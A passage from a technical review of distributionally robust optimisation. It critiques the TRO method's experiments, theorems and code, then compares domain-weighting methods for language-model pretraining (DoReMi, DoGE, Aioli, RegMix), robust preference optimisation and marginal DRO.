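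The gains are smallest on photographs, where DomainBed also gives some idea of the random variation. On PACS, TRO's average is 0.8 points above ERM's, with reported uncertainties of 0.4 and 0.5 points. Most of its 2.4-point lead over Group DRO comes from sketches, where TRO scored 78.2% and Group DRO 72.1%, but ERM did best with 79.1%. On cartoons, TRO scored 82.1%, more than two points above Group DRO and four above ERM. TRO gained nothing on VLCS, which Qiao and Peng attribute to its groups being similar. Similar groups may all have the same centrality, in which case TRO gives them equal starting weights and becomes a compromise between ERM and Group DRO.

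For the five tasks outside DomainBed, the paper averages three runs with different random seeds but doesn't report their spread. The 0.017 difference on Sen1Floods11 was measured on a single flood and could easily be chance. The larger gaps on DG-15 and TPT-48 are less likely to be chance. But the paper describes a search over 30 combinations of settings for TRO and none for the other methods, so some of the gap between TRO and Group DRO may come from poor tuning of Group DRO.

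### Influence without the worst case

To find out which ingredient helps, Qiao and Peng removed the adversary. They fixed each group's weight at its starting value and trained on the weighted average loss. This is TRO with an infinitely strong penalty. On the north-to-south temperature task, the squared errors were:

| | All test states | States next to the training states | Two steps away | Farther |
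|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRO | 1.129 | 0.855 | 0.950 | 1.604 |
| Group DRO | 1.356 | 0.931 | 1.170 | 2.027 |
| ERM | 1.426 | 1.084 | 1.265 | 1.975 |
| Influence only | 1.829 | 1.320 | 1.604 | 2.635 |

Optimising over influential groups alone did worst at every distance. Its average error was 28% above ERM's, while TRO's was 21% below. Replacing the worst groups with influential ones raised the error by more than a third, so on this task the claim that optimising over worst-case "rather than" influential groups harms resilience is false if taken literally. Qiao and Peng conclude that TRO does well because it combines worst-case and influential groups.

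The data-driven graph for this task favoured New York, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts. If the starting weights were concentrated on a few neighbouring states, fixed weighting would have made little use of the data from the other northern states, which may be why it failed. The adversary can correct this, because it moves weight to any state whose loss becomes high.

But the table doesn't show that the graph helps, because it leaves out TRO with equal starting weights for all groups. With those weights and a moderate penalty, TRO is a softened Group DRO that spreads the weight over several bad groups instead of concentrating it on the worst one. Softening alone might have brought the error below 1.356. VLCS comes closest to this control, if its groups do have equal centralities, and there softening brought no improvement. But VLCS is a single photograph benchmark with similar groups, so it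 is weak evidence about temperatures in 48 states. Running TPT-48 with equal starting weights would separate the effect of softening from that of influence.

The results on Sen1Floods11 raise a similar doubt. The graph looks sensible, with the floods in India and Nigeria most central, which Qiao and Peng suggest is because heavy rain caused both. The floods in Ghana and Cambodia were least central, which they link to unusual causes such as a dam collapse. Yet the model's score was stable over a wide range of penalty strengths and was best at 0.01. If training almost entirely on the worst group and training with nearly fixed weights give similar scores, the choice of weights matters little. However, these scores come from held-out images of the training floods, and the weights could matter more for a new flood.

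### What the theorems establish

Two of the paper's three theorems concern the speed of training. For convex losses, TRO gets within $\epsilon$ of the solution of its training problem in about $1/\epsilon^2$ steps, which is the best possible rate for problems of this type. For non-convex losses, it takes about $1/\epsilon^4$ steps to reach a point where training can settle. Neither result depends on how good the starting weights are, so both would hold for weights chosen at random.

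Theorem 3 concerns the unseen group, with distribution $P$. Let $\Lambda$ be the set of mixtures of the $m$ training groups that the penalty allows, and $B$ an upper limit on the loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_P(f) \;\le\; R_{\hat P_\Lambda}(f,q) + 2\mathfrak{R}_{\mathbf n}(\mathcal H,\Lambda) + B\, D(P\,\|\,P_\Lambda) + B\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\log\frac{|\Lambda|}{\delta}}.$$

The expected loss on the unseen group is at most the sum of four terms: the loss on the training mixture, a term for the flexibility of the model, $B$ times the distance from the unseen group to the mixtures, and a term for sampling error. Qiao and Peng argue that the graph makes this bound tight by reducing the distance term, as long as the unseen group is a mixture of the training groups. They also state that the bound is lower for TRO than for DRO. The appendix contains proofs of the other two theorems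 but not of this one.

The argument about distance doesn't work if the distance is from the unseen group to the nearest allowed mixture. Group DRO already allows every mixture of the training groups, so removing some of them can't reduce that distance and may increase it. If the unseen group is itself a mixture of the training groups, the distance under Group DRO is already zero.

The distance could instead be measured to the one mixture that the method trains on. The graph could then help, but only if the central groups resemble the unseen group more than the worst groups do. The theorem takes the distance as given and doesn't prove that they do, so the link between centrality and the unseen group remains a hypothesis.

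Restricting the mixtures can still lower the other terms. In the three-group example, Group DRO's highest loss over all mixtures is 1.0. If the allowed mixtures are no further from the prior than the weights 35%, 45% and 20%, the highest loss is 0.72. That is a better guarantee for an unseen group that is such a mixture. But if the unseen group is just like group 1, the model's loss on it is 1.0, and 0.72 understates this loss until the distance term is added back. Shrinking a Wasserstein ball involves the same trade-off.

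There are also problems with applying the bound to the experiments. The bound requires the unseen group to be a mixture of the training groups. This condition fails in DG-15, where each class in each group is a cloud of points around its own centre, because no mixture of clouds around six centres is exactly a cloud around a seventh. The last term is also large as printed, because $m$ is the number of groups. With six groups, losses between 0 and 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, the term is at least 0.5, so the bound barely limits an error rate. Perhaps $m$ was meant to be the number of examples, which would make the term much smaller.

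### When the central group is the wrong one

Whether betweenness picks a useful training group depends on where the target group is. Suppose three training groups form a chain, A–B–C, and the target T lies beyond C. Among the training groups, only the path from A to C passes through another group, which is B. So the data-driven graph gives B 58% of the starting weight and C 21%, although C is nearest to the target.

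A physical graph that includes T corrects this. The path from A to T passes through B and C, and the path from B to T passes through C. C now has a centrality of 2, B has 1 and A has 0, so C gets 67% of the weight, B 24% and A 9%.

Suppose the quantity to predict is 1 in A, 2 in B, 3 in C and 4 in T, and the model may only choose one number for all of them, under squared loss. The results on T are:

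| Training method | Prediction | Squared error on T |
|---|---|---|
| ERM or Group DRO | 2 | 4 |
| TRO with the data-driven graph, at any penalty strength | 2 | 4 |
| Fixed weights from the graph that includes T | 2.58 | 2.0 |
| C alone | 3 | 1 |

Data-driven centrality makes no difference in this symmetrical example, and it could do harm in a less symmetrical one. If the target were near B, between A and C, favouring the central group would be right. Betweenness among known groups is therefore a reasonable guide for interpolation, where new cases fall between old ones. But Qiao and Peng motivate their method with the difficulty of extrapolation, where new cases fall outside the range of old ones, as Hurricane Ida's flood may have.

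TRO with a physical graph also used information about where the test groups were, which ERM and Group DRO didn't have. A forecaster who moves a model from the northern states to the southern ones does have this information, so using it is legitimate, but a fair comparison would give it to the other methods as well. This advantage doesn't explain all of TRO's success, because the data-driven graph doesn't use the test groups and did slightly better than the physical one on both artificial problems and both temperature tasks. On the north-to-south task, for example, its squared error was 1.129, compared with 1.177 for the physical graph.

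That result is encouraging for TRO but doesn't fit well with the explanation of why it works. If connection to the target is what matters, the graph that contains the target should have an advantage. Qiao and Peng suggest that the data-driven graph captures the relations between the groups more accurately than a map does. This is plausible for weather, since two states on the same coast can have more similar climates than two that share a border. The gain might also have little to do with either graph.

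### What the released code adds

The public code supports the second reading for at least one data set. It halves the squared distance, so a weight differs from its starting value by $(L_e - \bar L)/\lambda$ until some weight reaches zero. On DG-60 the code sets $\lambda$ to 0.001, so a group whose loss is only 0.001 above average would gain 100 percentage points of weight. The starting weights therefore have almost no effect unless all the losses are nearly equal, and TRO is almost pure Group DRO. The two methods still update the weights differently. In TRO a group that has lost all its weight can regain it quickly, while Group DRO's weights depend on all past losses. If the published results used this setting, most of TRO's 11-point lead over Group DRO on DG-60 probably comes from the update rule rather than the graph.

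On DG-15 the strength is at the opposite extreme, 100. A loss one unit above average should then move a group's weight by only one point, so the ideal weights are almost the same as the starting ones. But the code uses a step size of 1 with this strength, which makes each correction 100 times as large as the gap it is meant to close. The weights therefore overshoot and can jump between groups instead of settling.

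The code also computes the starting weights differently, dividing each group's centrality by the sum over all groups instead of using softmax as the paper does. On DG-15, the data-driven graph gives the sixth training group a centrality of 0.4 and the others zero, so the sixth group gets all the starting weight. Softmax would give it 23%, or 92% if the centrality were a raw count of paths, as in the paper's formula.

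The code also seems to mix up the order of the groups. It lists the DG-15 starting weights in the paper's order, from group 1 to group 6, but lists the losses in the order the groups are stored, which is 1, 3, 4, 6, 2, 5. The weight intended for group 6 therefore goes to group 5. With the physical graph, the weights intended for groups 2, 5 and 6 go to groups 3, 2 and 5. Group 1 comes first in both lists, so the error does not affect the observation that Group DRO favours it. DG-60 is also unaffected, because its groups are stored in the order they are listed.

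Qiao and Peng's published code may not be the exact version used for the paper. If it is, TRO's ten-point lead over ERM on DG-15 came from a different set of groups than the paper reports, so it is poor evidence that choosing influential groups caused the improvement. The repository still lists the temperature and DomainBed experiments as unfinished, which makes the ablation on TPT-48, the temperature dataset, hard to check.

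### Follow-up work and a later comparison

The idea first appeared in a workshop paper by Qiao and Peng, *Graph-Relational Distributionally Robust Optimization*, which covers graphs that are fully or only partly known. Later papers applied it in new settings. *Beyond the Federation* (2024) presents Topology-aware Federated Learning, a method for organisations that train a model together without sharing their data. The method alternates between learning a graph of the participants and training the model, and uses centrality to find "influential clients".

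*Ensemble Pruning for Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Qiao and Peng) builds a graph of trained models instead of data groups and uses it to select models whose predictions complement one another. *Structure-informed Risk Minimization for Robust Ensemble Learning* (Qiao, Chen and Peng, 2025) uses the structure of the training distributions to weight the models in an ensemble. A University of Delaware dissertation, *Topology-informed robust optimization for out-of-distribution generalization*, presents TRO as the first of four approaches. Another relaxes worst-case constraints to generate varied artificial training groups that keep their meaning. These works extend the use of graphs, but they are not independent tests of TRO.

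No independent replication seems to have been published. *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) comes closest, as it includes TRO among the methods compared with its own, D³G. It uses a different split of DG-15, with five groups each for training, validation and testing. TRO reached 56.3%, ahead of Group DRO at 47.7% and ERM at 44.0%. Group DRO had lost to ERM by 15 points on Qiao and Peng's split. Group DRO's standard deviation over three seeds was 9 points, so three runs are weak evidence for ranking methods on this data set.

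They also ran six tests on real data: the two temperature tasks, two on recognising land use from satellite images, and two on predicting whether a molecule binds to a protein that was not in the training data. The land-use score is the accuracy in the worst region. The binding score is 100% for a perfect ranking of molecules and 50% for a random one.

| | ERM | Group DRO | TRO | D³G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
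| Temperature, north to south (squared error) | 0.445 | 0.413 | 0.371 | 0.342 |
| Temperature, east to west (squared error) | 0.328 | 0.434 | 0.281 | 0.236 |
| Land use, Asia | 26.1% | 26.2% | 26.9% | 28.1% |
| Land use, worldwide | 34.9% | 31.2% | 37.5% | 39.5% |
| Binding, 140 proteins | 74.1% | 74.0% | 74.9% | 78.7% |
| Binding, 121 proteins | 71.9% | 71.6% | 72.5% | 77.2% |

TRO beat both ERM and Group DRO in all six tests, which is the best outside support for it. Several of the differences are within the variation between runs, but the result on the worldwide land-use task is clearer. Group DRO had lower worst-region accuracy than ERM on that task, even though it trains for the worst group. The task involves a shift over time as well as between regions, and protecting the worst training group didn't protect the worst region in the test. In five of the six tests, at least one other established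 method that trains a single model for all groups did better than TRO, though it was a different method each time or almost every time.

Yao and colleagues gave every method background information about the groups, such as location, as extra input. D³G also uses this information to relate each training group to the target. It trains a separate final part of the network for each training group and, at test time, averages their predictions, with more weight on groups related to the target. To show why this weighting can matter, they consider groups whose correct prediction is the input multiplied by a number $d$ that varies evenly between 0 and 1. An equal average of the groups always multiplies by one half, so its mean squared error stays at $1/12$ for inputs of variance one, however many groups or examples there are. An average over related groups improves as more groups become available,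 provided that groups with similar background information have similar correct predictions.

Part of D³G's advantage over TRO comes from its separate network parts, which helped even when every group counted equally. On the larger binding task, D³G scored 76.2% with equal weights, above TRO's 74.9%, and 77.7% with weights based on known relations. Relations have to be accurate to help, though. On land use in Asia, relations that the network learned without starting from known ones gave 21.2%, compared with 26.9% for equal weights.

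A simpler test by Yao and colleagues separates the value of the weights from the value of the network. They took a model trained by ERM and trained it further on data weighted by each group's relation to the target:

| | ERM | TRO | ERM, then training weighted towards the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use, Asia | 26.1% | 26.9% | 27.0% |
| Land use, worldwide | 34.9% | 37.5% | 36.4% |
| Binding, 140 proteins | 74.1% | 74.9% | 76.3% |
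| Binding, 121 proteins | 71.9% | 72.5% | 74.3% |

Yao and colleagues' weighting beat ERM on all four tasks and TRO on three of them, without using an adversary. Qiao and Peng's weighting by influence alone predicted much worse than ERM. The tasks differ, so the comparison is indirect, but a likely reason for the contrast is that Yao and colleagues weighted groups by their relation to the target, while Qiao and Peng weighted them by their place among the training groups.

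## Should language models be trained on the hardest domains or the most useful ones?

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a large body of text drawn from several sources, or domains, such as web pages, books, code and scientific papers. Its developers must decide what share of the training each domain gets. These shares are group weights, so developers face the same choice between prioritising the worst groups and the influential ones. Researchers have built methods of both kinds and compared them directly.

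Most of the comparisons use perplexity, which is the exponential of a model's average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 16 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

### Two update rules

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, start from Group DRO. They first train a small reference model on a default mixture of domains. They then train a second small model, the proxy, against an adversary that raises the weight of domains where the proxy does worse than the reference. If $\ell_\theta$ and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ are the two models' losses on a token, then the excess loss of domain $i$ and its new weight are

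$$\lambda_i = \operatorname{average}_{\text{tokens in } i}\, \max\{\ell_\theta - \ell_{\text{ref}},\, 0\}, \qquad \alpha_i^{\text{new}} \propto \alpha_i\, e^{\eta \lambda_i}.$$

This is the same update as Group DRO's, including the rescaling, but with excess loss in place of loss. DoReMi also mixes in a tiny, equal amount of weight for every domain. At the end, Xie and colleagues average the weights over the whole run, discard the proxy and train a much larger model in the ordinary way on text sampled with the averaged weights.

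Excess loss is closer to regret than to plain worst-case loss, because it ignores difficulty that the proxy and reference models share. Poetry may be hard for any model to predict, but if the two models have similar losses on it, it gets little extra weight. True regret would compare the proxy with the best model for each domain, whereas DoReMi compares it with one model trained on one mixture. If the reference learned a domain badly, excess loss understates how much the proxy could still improve. Clipping at zero also adds some noise, because a proxy that matches the reference on average still has a positive excess loss if it does better on some tokens and worse on others.

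Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2023), in *DoGE*, weight domains by gradient alignment instead. They need only one small proxy model and no reference. The score of domain $j$ and its new weight are

$$W_j = \nabla L_j \cdot \sum_i \nabla L_i, \qquad \alpha_j^{\text{new}} \propto \alpha_j\, e^{\eta W_j/\mu},$$

where $\mu$ controls how slowly the weights move. A domain gains weight if a training step on it lowers the total loss over all domains. The sum includes domain $j$ itself, so the score has two parts: the help that $j$ gives to the other domains, and the squared length of its own gradient, which tends to be large when the model still has a lot to learn there. DoGE therefore gives some credit for difficulty as well. If the modeller has a particular target in mind, the target's gradient replaces the sum.

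An invented example with three domains shows one step of each rule. Each domain's weight starts at one third, the step size and $\mu$ are both 1, no token needs clipping, and the model has two parameters.

| | Web text | Code | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the proxy | 3.3 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Loss of the reference | 3.1 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| Excess loss | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **Weight after a plain Group DRO step** | 24% | 4% | 72% |
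| **Weight after a DoReMi step** | 29% | 44% | 27% |
| Gradient | (0.6, 0.4) | (−0.2, 0.6) | (0.5, 0) |
| DoGE score | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| **Weight after a DoGE step** | 45% | 27% | 28% |
| **The same, for a target with gradient (0, 1)** | 35% | 42% | 23% |

Plain Group DRO favours poetry, which has the highest loss. DoReMi favours code, where the proxy model's loss exceeds the reference model's by the most. DoGE favours web text, because 0.42 of its score is help for the other two domains, compared with 0.20 for poetry and 0.02 for code. When the target is something like a programming manual, DoGE favours code too.

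### Which rule gave better models?

Xie and colleagues ran DoReMi on the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 domains. They used models with 280 million parameters to find the domain weights, then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on those weights. Compared with a baseline model trained on the Pile's default weights, it had lower perplexity on all 22 domains and scored 6.5 points higher in average accuracy on five language tasks. It reached the baseline's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer training steps. Finding the weights took 8% as much computing as the main training run.

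The share of general web text rose from 11% to 61% and that of arXiv papers fell from 10.5% to 0.4%, yet the model predicted arXiv papers better than before. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, leaving more training time for the domains in between, which help with all the others. If so, the worst-case rule succeeded partly because it favoured a domain that improves prediction on the others.

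Two of their other experiments count against a simple preference for the hardest domains. The gains were smaller when they used only the proxy's loss, without subtracting the reference's, and also when they favoured the domains that were easiest for the reference. They also evaluated the proxy itself, which Group DRO trains directly against the worst case. At 1 billion parameters, a model trained on the default weights had a loss of 1.94 on its worst domain. The proxy's worst-domain loss was higher, at 2.11, while that of a same-sized model trained on the proxy's averaged weights was slightly lower, at 1.92.

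Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi compared both methods on SlimPajama, which has seven domains. Their proxy models had 82 million parameters and their final models had 684 million. They also ran DoReMi a second time with five times as many steps for finding the weights.

| | Equal weights | DoReMi, 10,000 steps | DoReMi, 50,000 steps | DoGE, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average perplexity | 16.5 | 17.2 | 16.1 | 15.8 |
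| Highest perplexity on any domain | 49.1 | 56.1 | 42.6 | 44.6 |
| Domains where it beat equal weights | – | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Accuracy on six reasoning tasks | 50.6% | 49.8% | 51.5% | 52.3% |

With equal numbers of steps, DoGE did better than DoReMi on every row. The longer DoReMi run had the lowest worst-domain perplexity, which is what a worst-case method aims for, and DoGE had the lowest average perplexity.

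Both leads depend on the measure, however. The averages in the table are exponentials of the average loss. Averaging the seven perplexities directly puts the longer DoReMi run slightly ahead, at 22.6 against 22.8. DoReMi is designed to lower excess loss over a reference model rather than worst-domain perplexity, and DoGE did better on excess loss. Relative to the model with equal weights, the longer DoReMi run's perplexity was 16% higher on arXiv papers, while DoGE's largest increase was 4%, on code from GitHub. The small proxies may also have put DoReMi at a disadvantage, since Xie and colleagues recommend 280 million parameters and had much smaller gains with 70 million.

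Equal weights are harder to beat than either paper suggests. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of SlimPajama domains and compared several methods against stratified sampling, which here gives every domain the same share. The table shows the change in average perplexity, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Domains | Stratified | DoReMi | DoGE | Aioli |
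|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, StackExchange | 16.5 | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| GitHub, C4 (web text) | 36.0 | +5.3 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Books, StackExchange | 47.2 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| arXiv, books, StackExchange | 35.1 | −0.4 | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| Common Crawl (web text), GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | +6.9 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| All seven | 26.4 | +0.7 | +0.9 | −0.2 |

DoReMi beat stratified sampling in three of the six settings, and DoGE did so in only one. Shorter searches made the results worse. When each method's search for weights was limited to half a training run, perplexity on all seven domains was 28.8 with DoReMi and 32.3 with DoGE.

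Chen, Hu and colleagues explain these results by writing the methods in one notation. Suppose the loss on domain $i$ after the next round of training is

$$L_i^{\text{next}} = L_i - b\sum_j A_{ij}\, p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of domain $j$ and $A_{ij}$ measures how much training on $j$ lowers the loss on $i$. DoReMi's update amounts to setting every $A_{ij}$ to zero except where $i = j$, as if no domain could help another. DoGE fills in the whole table with gradient alignments. When the researchers estimated the true table by trying out many mixtures, an equation of this form fitted the losses very well, but the numbers that the methods put into it were often far off. The closer a method's numbers were to the true ones, the more it tended to improve on stratified sampling.

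Aioli, developed by the researchers who ran this test, trains briefly on each domain in turn, measures how every domain's loss changes, and raises the weight of the domains that help most in total. It was the only method in the test that beat stratified sampling in all six settings, though by only about 1% or less in most of them. Like the other usefulness methods, it favours domains that help the most, but it measures that help instead of inferring it from gradients at a single point.

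### Domains missing from the training data

The perplexities so far come from new text in the same domains that the models trained on, so they don't measure out-of-distribution resilience. The average weights each domain equally, and a better training mixture can improve it just by using a limited training run more efficiently, without any distribution shift. The reasoning tasks do involve some shift, since they look different from ordinary text, but nobody measured how much.

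Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi left each of the seven SlimPajama domains out of training in turn, used a small sample of the missing domain as the target for DoGE's gradient, and trained models with 124 million parameters on the other six. Perplexity on the missing domain was lower than with equal weights in all seven cases, by between 7% for Wikipedia and 29% for Common Crawl. The advantage remained after both models trained further on the target, although it shrank from 12% to 3% for arXiv papers.

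The largest gains, on Common Crawl and C4, are the least relevant to unseen distributions. Chen, Hu and colleagues point out that C4 is a subset of Common Crawl, so a model trained on one has already seen text much like the other. Catalan and Dutch overlap less directly with the training data, which were Wikipedia articles in English, German, Spanish, French and Russian. DoGE gave more weight to French and Spanish when the target was Catalan, and to German when it was Dutch. Perplexity on the target fell faster than with equal weights.

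These results support choosing influential domains, in the sense of helpful ones, but they required data from the target, and Qiao and Peng's claim is about unseen targets. Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi left DoReMi out of this test because it cannot use a separate target. They could still have tested the claim fairly by running DoReMi and a version of DoGE on the six remaining domains, without any data from the seventh, and comparing their perplexity on the seventh.

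*GRAPE* (Fan, Glarou and Jaggi, 2025) combines the two ideas, using difficulty to weight the target tasks and usefulness to weight the training domains. The modeller names several target tasks. As in Group DRO, an adversary raises the weight of the tasks whose loss is falling most slowly relative to its current level. The method then uses gradient alignment to raise the weight of the training domains that help those tasks.

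On six reasoning tasks, models with 0.7 billion parameters averaged 48.1% accuracy with equal weights, 48.7% with DoGE and 49.6% with GRAPE. DoGE improved on equal weights in three tasks and GRAPE in all six, though in one by only a hundredth of a point. In a second experiment, models trained on six major languages were tested on eight others, including Polish, Turkish and Ukrainian. GRAPE had lower perplexity than DoGE and equal weights on all eight. The training text contained none of the target languages, but GRAPE again used samples of them to set the weights, so it protects against neglecting one of several known targets, not against an unknown one.

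### What developers do now

DoReMi and DoGE are now mainly of historical interest. Since about 2024, many researchers have preferred to train a large number of very small models on different mixtures, fit a formula that predicts the loss from the mixture, and pick the mixture with the best prediction. RegMix is a well-known method of this kind. One common formula for the loss on task $i$, given shares $p_j$ of the domains, is

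$$L_i(p) = c_i + a_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij}\, p_j\Big),$$

where $a_i$ is positive and a negative $t_{ij}$ means that more text from domain $j$ lowers the loss on task $i$. This measures helpfulness by experiment, with no gradients and no adversary.

The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its Olmo models with their data, chose mixtures this way. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the developers used proxy models of 30 million parameters to set the shares of sources, web topics and programming languages. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) detail the method behind the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. The method is meant to minimise average loss across tasks in mathematics, code and question answering. They add a limit on how often scarce text may repeat, because the best predicted mixture can require more text from a domain than exists.

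In their largest test, with 64 domains and models of 1 billion parameters, the learned mixtures improved average task performance by about 12% over sampling in proportion to domain size, and matched it in a third of the training steps. Proportional sampling is a weaker baseline for some purposes than the equal shares used in *Aioli*, so the 12% isn't comparable with the gains there. Chen, Murray and colleagues write that DoReMi and DoGE work in some settings but that earlier analysis found flaws in the methods' update rules. That analysis is *Aioli*, which has the same first author.

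The Olmo team had a list of tasks and could test mixtures against it, so they had little reason to guard against the worst domain. Their approach shows which problem they wanted to solve, but one developer's practice can't settle the question. An average over tasks also lets a large gain on one task offset a loss on another, a weakness that GRAPE tries to correct.

Recent comparisons tend to favour newer methods over DoReMi. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) predicts a good mixture for each stage of training instead of one for the whole run. With a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 25 billion tokens of the Pile, it outperformed both RegMix and DoReMi across 13 tasks. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 48.5% for its own method, 48.2% for RegMix and 46.2% for AutoScale, another prediction-based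 method. It also criticises DoReMi for putting 61% of the weight on a single web domain, but RegMix put 87% on the same domain, so worst-case methods are not the only ones that produce extreme weights.

Methods that change the data mixture during training still differ over which domains to favour. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), describes several. ADO favours domains where another example would lower the loss most, Velocitune favours those furthest behind their expected progress, and TiKMiX uses group influence functions. The survey also reports that equal and proportional sampling remain strong baselines, and that a mixture that works well in one setting often fails with a different model, data set or training length. A domain's usefulness, like its difficulty, therefore depends on the setting. Code and mathematics, for example,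 can speed up learning when the training budget is small, but more varied web text may matter more in long runs.

### Robust preference training

After this first stage, developers often train a model on pairs of answers where a person or another model has marked the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this with a margin $m$, which measures how much more the model favours the better answer over the worse one than it did before this training. The loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, falls as $m$ grows, so ordinary DPO keeps pushing the margin up.

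Preferences differ between groups of people, so in 2024 Ramesh and co-authors proposed group-robust preference optimisation, which applies Group DRO to this loss. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, add two more adversaries. Their method protects against changes at three levels, each with its own radius:

- The shares of the groups may change by a limited amount.
- Each prompt may move a limited distance in the space of numbers that represent it inside the model, as in the adversarial training of Sinha and colleagues.
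- A fraction $\rho$ of the preference labels may flip.

The label adversary has a simple effect. Flipping a label changes the loss from $\log(1+e^{-m})$ to $\log(1+e^{m})$, which is exactly $m$ higher. If the margin is positive, the worst case therefore adds $\rho m$ to the loss, and the sum is lowest at

$$m^* = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 5\%$, the best margin is 2.9, which corresponds to 95% confidence in the marked answer. A larger $\rho$ makes the model less confident, and at 50% the labels no longer affect the model.

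Jian and Yang built their main test from a data set of short texts that express emotions. They sorted the examples into six groups by similarity, then changed the shares of the groups, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, changed the rule that decides which answer is better, or did all three. The table gives worst-group accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, trained with none, one or all of the adversaries.

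| Change at test time | DPO | Groups only | Prompts only | Labels only | All three (TPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 77.3% | 83.8% | 78.3% | 85.1% |
| Group shares | 76.2% | 76.8% | 80.4% | 78.0% | 81.7% |
| Prompts | 77.0% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 79.8% | 82.6% |
| Preferences | 78.2% | 79.2% | 83.0% | 80.0% | 82.3% |
| All three | 76.4% | 76.1% | 79.7% | 76.1% | 79.9% |

TPO beat DPO in every row, by 3.5 to 7.3 points. But the group adversary alone, which Jian and Yang treat as equivalent to the method of Ramesh and co-authors, changed worst-group accuracy by between −0.5 and +1.3 points. Most of the gain came from moving the prompts, even when only the groups' shares had changed. On a second model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, the group adversary's effect was also small, at under a point in either direction. An older method that puts a single Wasserstein ball around all the preference data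 improved worst-group accuracy in every row on Qwen but did worse than DPO in four of the five rows on LLaMA, so results on one model may not hold on another.

The test contains no new groups. Changing the shares only alters the mix of the same six clusters, and Group DRO is designed for such shifts. The altered prompts and preferences are larger changes, but the examples still come from the same clusters, and the changes are of the kinds that TPO trains against. The gains are therefore mostly on the worst group in the training data.

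Jian and Yang also tested models on six public benchmarks not used in training, from difficult science questions to IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a label radius of 0.5%, TPO raised the IFEval score from DPO's 75.4 to 79.6. Scores on the other five benchmarks changed by 0 to 1.2 points. With the label adversary switched off, the IFEval score was 77.6, so about half of the gain came from the group and prompt adversaries together. The benchmark results don't separate the effects of those two, so it's unclear whether extra weight on the worst groups helped at all on tasks outside the training data.

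## Can the uncertainty set be limited to plausible shifts?

The separate limits that TPO puts on groups, prompts and labels are an example of a wider strategy, in which the modeller keeps the worst-case objective but uses knowledge of the problem to restrict which distributions the adversary may choose. This addresses one of Qiao and Peng's criticisms, because if every distribution in the set is plausible, the worst case is plausible too. However, the protection then depends on the quality of that knowledge.

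### Fixing what cannot change

A modeller who trusts the relation between rainfall and flooding has no reason to guard against changes in it. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, build this trust into the objective. Their method, marginal DRO, lets the adversary select a subgroup by its inputs alone:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{Q_X}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q_X}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\mid x\big]\Big],$$

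where $Q_X$ can be any subgroup that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the inputs. The inner expectation averages over all the outcomes an input can have, so the adversary cannot pick out records whose outcome was just bad luck. This is CVaR applied to the average loss at each input instead of the loss on each record.

Suppose two of the eight storms that brought 30 mm of rain caused floods, and both storms that brought 60 mm did too. A model predicts a 25% chance of a flood at 30 mm and a 40% chance at 60 mm.

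| Storms | Loss on each record | Average loss at this rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mm, flood (2 records) | 1.39 | 0.56 |
| 30 mm, no flood (6 records) | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 60 mm, flood (2 records) | 0.92 | 0.92 |

CVaR on the worst 20% puts all the weight on the two floods at 30 mm. Training on them would raise the 30 mm forecast, which already matches the records. Marginal DRO instead puts all the weight on the 60 mm storms, where the forecast is too low.

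In most data hardly any two records share the same inputs, so the average has to come from similar records. Duchi and colleagues therefore limit how quickly the adversary's weights can vary. In their preferred version, the weights of two records may differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them. The method is ERM when $L=0$, since all weights are then equal, and turns into ordinary DRO as $L$ grows. The proven rate of learning is so slow that, with ten inputs, halving the error could take about 2,000 times as much data. The method learned far faster than that in their simulations, and with 50 inputs it overtook both ERM and ordinary DRO once there were more than 1,000 examples.

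On the COMPAS data, Duchi and colleagues divided defendants into two groups in seven ways, such as by age, race or sex, and measured the error in the worse-off group. ERM's error was between 37.5% and 37.9% in six of the splits and 44.6% in the split between young people and everyone else. Two versions of ordinary DRO raised these errors by 1.2 to 10.9 points. Marginal DRO with $L=0.001$ lowered them by 1.1 to 2.6 points in six splits, but did not reduce the error in the split by youth, where it was highest.

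In a test with a larger shift, they trained linear models on 1,500 red wines to predict quality ratings from chemical measurements, then tested them on white wines. Marginal DRO had a lower loss than ERM and ordinary DRO, both on white wines overall and on their worst subgroups, for values of $L$ from 0.1 to 300. The paper gives the size of the gain only in a graph. White wines are not a subgroup of red wines, so the method's guarantee doesn't cover this case.

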